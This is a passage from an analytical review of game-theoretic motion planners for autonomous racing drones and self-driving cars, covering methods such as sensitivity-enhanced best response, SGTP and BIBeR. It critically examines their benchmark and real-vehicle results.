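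That difference is far too large to be chance, but the comparison changed how the highway cars planned as well as how the merging car did. In the baseline, the highway cars also planned around constant-speed forecasts. In the ALGAMES runs, they appear to have followed the solution of the game, making room as the merging car's plan required. The result shows that a group of cars playing the game merges better than a group forecasting constant speeds. Testing whether one game-playing car does better in ordinary traffic would require keeping the traffic the same and changing only the merging car's planner.

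### Racing by getting in the way

In a race, the rival can run a different planner. *A Real-Time Game Theoretic Planner for Autonomous Two-Player Drone Racing* (Spica, Falanga and colleagues, 2018) gives each drone a payoff equal to its own progress along the track minus its rival's, $s_1 - s_2$ for drone 1. In ordinary iterative best response, drone 1 holds drone 2's path fixed when it plans, so $s_2$ is a constant. Drone 1 therefore plans only to fly as far as it can, and never to block drone 2.

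But the drones have to stay a minimum distance apart, so drone 1's path limits how far drone 2 can get. Sensitivity-enhanced best response restores this effect. Write $s_2^*(\theta_1)$ for the most progress drone 2 can make against drone 1's path $\theta_1$. Drone 1 then maximises

$$s_1(\theta_1) - \alpha\, s_2^*(\theta_1)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how aggressive it is. No simple formula gives $s_2^*$, so the planner uses its slope. Solving drone 2's problem produces a Lagrange multiplier $\mu_2$ for the distance constraint $\gamma(\theta_1, \theta_2) \le 0$, and the slope is

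$$\frac{ds_2^*}{d\theta_1} = -\mu_2\, \frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial \theta_1}$$

When the drones are far apart, the multiplier is zero and drone 1 plans as if it were alone. When the constraint binds, drone 1 can gain by flying faster or by moving towards drone 2's predicted path. Suppose drone 2 is stuck directly behind drone 1. If drone 1 flies 10 centimetres less, so does drone 2, so drone 1's payoff is $(1-\alpha)s_1$ plus a constant. Drone 1 keeps flying forward if $\alpha$ is below 1, and gains nothing by advancing if $\alpha$ is 1.

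Spica and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is small enough and the procedure converges, the result satisfies the first-order conditions for a Nash equilibrium. In the proof, the extra term changes only the multipliers, so a converged solution is one of the many generalized equilibria that a shared constraint allows. The planner replans 20 times per second, running a fixed number of rounds each time without waiting for convergence.

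Drones flew 900 simulated one-lap races, with the same 150 starting positions for each of six pairings of planners. The game planner's rivals were a predict-first planner, which assumed that its opponent would fly straight ahead at full speed, and a reactive rule that avoids collisions without looking ahead. The faster drone, at 0.6 metres per second against 0.5, always started behind. The reactive rule lost every race. With the faster drone, the game planner overtook the predict-first planner in about 30% of races, and with the slower one it kept its lead in the vast majority, often by moving sideways to block.

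The experiment did not include races between two predict-first drones, so we can't tell how often a fast predict-first drone would pass a slow one. The slow predict-first drone could not plan a block, yet it kept its lead in about 70% of races against the faster game planner, so passing on this track was hard regardless of the planner. The game planner probably did help in defence, but by less than its record suggests.

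When attacking, the game planner moved sideways more than it needed to because it assumed, as the theory does, that its rival was running the same planner and would block. Spica and colleagues describe this as overestimating the opponent. Their test with real quadcopters could not measure either effect, because both drones ran the game planner on a course too small for overtaking.

*Game Theoretic Planning for Self-Driving Cars in Competitive Scenarios* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapted the method to cars by adding bicycle kinematics and limits on curvature and acceleration. Its planner significantly outperformed a predict-first baseline in simulation, in races between two scale cars and on a full-size car racing a simulated rival. *Game Theoretic Motion Planning for Multi-robot Racing* (Wang, Spica and Schwager, 2020) extended the method to several opponents. In *Strategizing at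 Speed* (Papuc, Peters and colleagues, 2026), a real drone with a game-theoretic planner overtook one whose planner forecast constant velocity, through a gate on a figure-of-eight track.

These results agree with the car races that Rowold and colleagues simulated, where equilibrium planning helped a leading car most when its rival was cautious. The results are good evidence that a game planner can exploit a rival that predicts first. Exploiting a rival is the goal in a race, but on a road it is a benefit only if the other driver does not mind.

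### Winning against copies

*SGTP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the optimiser inside iterative best response with random sampling. Each car in turn samples 128 control sequences and simulates them in parallel on a graphics processor. It scores each sequence for progress, blocking and distance from the other cars, then picks the best one that stays on the track and avoids collisions. After two rounds, the planning car computes one more best response.

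Equilibrium-Seeking Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Differential Games tested each planner in 42 three-car races on seven tracks. The planning car started last, and the other two cars had reference speeds 10% lower than its own. Each race lasted up to 50 seconds and stopped early if the planning car collided. The planning car won if it had covered more distance than both opponents by the end. In every row of the table, all three cars ran the same planner.

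| Planner | Races won | Wins without a collision | Average length of race | Computing time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGTP | 40 of 42 | 40 | 49.7 s | 0.10 s |
| SGTP without the game terms | 21 of 42 | 3 | 20.1 s | 0.12 s |
| Game terms without the collision check | 24 of 42 | 0 | 2.2 s | 0.08 s |
| Model predictive control | 39 of 42 | 1 | 10.6 s | 0.86 s |
| The same controller with best response | 36 of 42 | 2 | 12.5 s | 1.90 s |

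SGTP's 95% win rate is weak evidence that game planning helps, because a faster car should cover more distance than slower copies of itself, and ordinary model predictive control won only one race fewer. The bigger difference was that SGTP raced cleanly for almost the full 50 seconds, while the other planners usually crashed. Game theory does not seem to be the main reason, since adding best response to the model predictive controller hardly changed its record. Removing SGTP's game terms did hurt its performance, but those terms include the penalty for coming within a metre of another car, so the test does not isolate the effect of competition.

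Li and colleagues also ran 105 races in which two slowed SGTP cars defended against an attacker behind them that used model predictive control. They conclude that SGTP defends effectively, because only 3.88% of the attacker's wins were free of collisions. Since there were only 105 races, that percentage must be 4 wins out of 103, so the attacker covered more distance than both defenders in 103 races and collided in 99 of them. The races averaged 12 seconds, compared with 49 when all three cars ran SGTP.

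When a planner races copies of itself, it has its opponents' exact costs, and all the copies look for an equilibrium in the same way. Such a test can show that the planner runs fast enough and that several vehicles using it coordinate well. But it can miss serious faults, such as the collisions between mismatched equilibrium planners in Rowold and colleagues' races.

Testing a planner against copies of itself can even make inconsiderate driving look best. In the 500 simulated races of Liniger and Lygeros, both cars played the same game. When the leader ignored the follower and left it to avoid collisions, the car that started ahead also finished ahead in 384 races. When both cars took collisions into account, the number fell to 292, and adding a reward for blocking raised it to 329. Ignoring the car behind is effective when that car is a copy that always gives way, but a human driver might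 not give way.

Li and colleagues tested one kind of mismatch by adding noise to the predicted paths of the other cars. With the noise, the cars spent less than half as long racing side by side, and 94% of wins were collision-free even with the heaviest noise. This is useful evidence about inaccurate forecasts, but the opponents' objectives still matched the planner's assumptions.

### A learned forecast inside the game

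Road-driving benchmarks offer a better control, because researchers can put different planners into the same traffic. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, present Bayesian Iterative Best Response (BIBeR), which starts a game from the output of a neural network. For each nearby road user, the network forecasts five possible 4-second paths with a probability for each. A rule-based generator proposes 128 paths for the autonomous vehicle. Nobody computes new paths after that. The vehicles take turns changing the weights on their existing ones, using

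$$w \leftarrow w\, e^{cR}$$

where $R$ rewards a path for progress, comfort and distance from the paths that the others are likely to take. The number $c$, between 0 and 1, measures confidence. BIBeR raises it for a driver whose recent motion matched the game's forecast better than the network's original one, and lowers it otherwise.

Suppose the network predicts a 60% chance that the driver behind a gap holds speed and a 40% chance that they slow, and holding speed earns 1 less reward than slowing because the autonomous vehicle will probably merge. After one round, the chance of slowing rises to 64% if the confidence $c$ is 1, but only to 45% if $c = 0.2$. BIBeR runs ten rounds, and if the difference in reward stayed the same, the chance of slowing would reach 83% even with $c = 0.2$. Low confidence therefore delays the planner's reliance on the other driver more than it limits it. In tests,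 the confidence term improved the time-to-collision score, especially in lane changes, but had no consistent effect on the other scores.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested BIBeR in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded driving that scores planners out of 100 on safety, progress, comfort and obeying the rules. They used three sets of nuPlan scenes: Val14, which has 1,118 fairly ordinary scenes; Test14-random, a random selection; and Test14-hard, which has scenes where a strong rule-based planner did badly. They also used interPlan, which has 80 difficult scenes designed by hand, 30 of them lane changes in light to heavy traffic.

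The fairest baseline is SPDM, the planner that supplies BIBeR's 128 paths, because it chooses among the same paths but forecasts that everyone else will hold their speed. In the tests, the other cars followed either the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple car-following rule, or SMART, a neural network that imitates human traffic more closely.

| Scenes | SPDM, IDM traffic | BIBeR, IDM traffic | SPDM, SMART traffic | BIBeR, SMART traffic |
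|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 92.72 | 92.75 | 88.53 | 87.36 |
| Test14-random | 92.54 | 93.01 | 89.50 | 86.50 |
| Test14-hard | 80.75 | 83.00 | 75.01 | 75.72 |
| interPlan lane changes | 84.07 | 84.53 | 63.40 | 70.03 |

In IDM traffic, BIBeR used an extra filter that discarded some paths based on constant-speed forecasts. Without the filter, it scored lower there, at 81.17 on the lane changes.

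The advertised 11% improvement is a gain of 6.6 points, shown in the last pair of numbers in the table. It appears where game theory should help, in dense lane changes among cars that react somewhat like people. But the test had 30 scenes, so if each scene counts equally, two scenes going from complete failure to a perfect score would produce the whole gain. In ordinary scenes with the same traffic, SPDM did better.

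BIBeR has a much larger lead over older planners such as PDM-Closed, a well-known rule-based planner that scored 61.55 on the lane changes in IDM traffic, 23 points below BIBeR. Nearly all of that gap comes from the ability to change lanes, which SPDM has and PDM-Closed lacks.

In another experiment, the game added little in ordinary driving. On Test14-random with IDM traffic, BIBeR scored 61.88 before any updating, 89.89 after one round and 90.92 after ten. It always updates the autonomous vehicle first, so in the first round that vehicle responds to the network's original forecasts, as a predict-first planner would. Only the later rounds include other drivers' responses, and they added about one point. They also raised the total time from 183 to 257 milliseconds.

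Some benchmark settings cannot measure the benefit of influencing other cars. In nuPlan's non-reactive mode, the other cars replay their recorded paths whatever the planner does, so they won't make room for a planner that expects them to. On Val14 in this mode, PDM-Closed slightly outscored BIBeR, 92.84 to 91.92.

### Whether a joint forecast makes the game unnecessary

Constant speed is a weak forecast, and predict-first planners can now use much better ones. A joint predictor is a neural network that forecasts the paths of all road users together. It learns from recorded traffic in which drivers merge, yield and cut in, so its forecasts reflect those interactions. Nobody has to specify cost functions or assume that people play equilibria. The Washington recordings give this approach some support, because the fixed-motion model of Khakpour and colleagues fitted them almost as well as the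 full game did.

Distelzweig and colleagues object that a joint forecast fixes how an encounter will resolve. If it shows the autonomous vehicle waiting, the planner has to wait, even if merging ahead would work better. Their network forecasts each road user separately, so the planner can choose. When they replaced it with a joint predictor, BIBeR's score in IDM traffic fell from 89.79 to 81.85 on Val14 and from 55.59 to 49.37 on interPlan. These drops are weaker evidence for the objection than they appear, because the joint predictor came from a different system and may have been less accurate, and because BIBeR's update rule suits separate forecasts.

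A stronger objection is that joint forecasts capture correlations between drivers' actions rather than the effect of one driver's action on another's. Suppose half of all drivers make room for merging cars and half do not, whatever the merging car does. Human drivers can usually tell which kind they have met, so they merge in front of 90% of the accommodating drivers and 10% of the others. In the recordings, 90% of successful merges then involve a driver who made room. A planner that uses the joint forecast to predict how a neighbour will respond to a merge will therefore expect room 90% of the time, but if it merges without looking for the signs that people use, it will get room only 50% of the time.

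A game avoids this mistake by modelling what the neighbour would gain from making room, although the prediction is only as good as the assumed cost functions. A planner can also avoid it by learning how drivers respond to each candidate plan, without computing an equilibrium. DTPP, which does this, scored 67.88 on the interPlan lane changes in IDM traffic, well below BIBeR. But SPDM, which ignores reactions, scored 84.07, so other parts of these planners affect the score more than how they model interaction. The benchmark results support modelling reactions in dense lane changes, but they do not show that the model has to be a game.

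### Tests on real vehicles

Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, tested a game planner on a full-size Renault Zoé. On a closed track in Versailles, the Zoé met a human-driven car at an intersection without signals, and both turned left. The planner looks for a pair of plans that minimises the total amount the two drivers could gain by each changing only their own plan, which is zero at an equilibrium. It searches by moving a swarm of candidate pairs towards the best pair found so far.

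The search took under 50 milliseconds on average, and at every problem size tested it reached plans where the drivers' total estimated gain from switching was zero. This does not prove that the plans are an equilibrium, because the search compares each plan only with a random sample of alternatives. If the sample misses an alternative that a driver would prefer, the estimated gain is too low.

Naidja and colleagues describe two encounters. In one, the Zoé slowed to about 2 metres per second and crossed after the other car had left the shared area. In the other, it crossed while the human driver was still some distance away. Both ended safely, but the cars used the shared area one after the other, and a predict-first planner might have handled them just as well. The experiment had no baseline that could test this.

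The planner on WATonoBus, an autonomous shuttle at the University of Waterloo in Canada, is simpler. In *Search-Based Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning Using Game Theory* (2025), Panahandeh, Pirani and colleagues give each road user a few possible next positions, which it reaches by keeping its heading or turning slightly. The planner tabulates every road user's cost for each combination of positions, then looks for a combination in which no road user would do better by changing only its own position. Some tables contain no such combination, and Panahandeh and colleagues leave that case to future work.

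The game determines only how the vehicles steer. A separate rule sets the shuttle's speed by assuming that everyone else will keep a constant speed, then slowing down or speeding up to keep clear of the nearest road user. The planner therefore still decides who goes first by predicting what others will do and then responding.

Panahandeh and colleagues compared their planner with two other game planners at a simulated intersection, in 10 runs each. Theirs needed about 1 second of computation for a 5-second scene, while the others took 46 and 178 seconds. The slowest was a version of iLQGames, which ran far faster in the intersection game of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, so the differences in computation time are probably due more to the implementations than to the methods.

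The reported test on the real shuttle covers one encounter, on a rainy day, when a parked car pulled out near a bus stop. The shuttle moved left, passed the car and returned to its path. The sensors placed the centre of the car near its rear at one moment and near its front left corner at another. An error of that size could easily matter more than the choice between a game planner and one that predicts first.

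None of these tests compared the driving records of a game planner and a predict-first planner over many kilometres among ordinary drivers. The tests come from universities, research institutes and Bosch, a car-parts supplier, and do not show that any robotaxi operator plans by computing equilibria. Distelzweig and colleagues, some of whom work at Bosch, write that game-theoretic methods "have seen limited adoption in autonomous driving". Even in full-size autonomous racing, Rowold and colleagues report that the established planners used in head-to-head races at the Indy Autonomous Challenge predicted their opponents first and then reacted.
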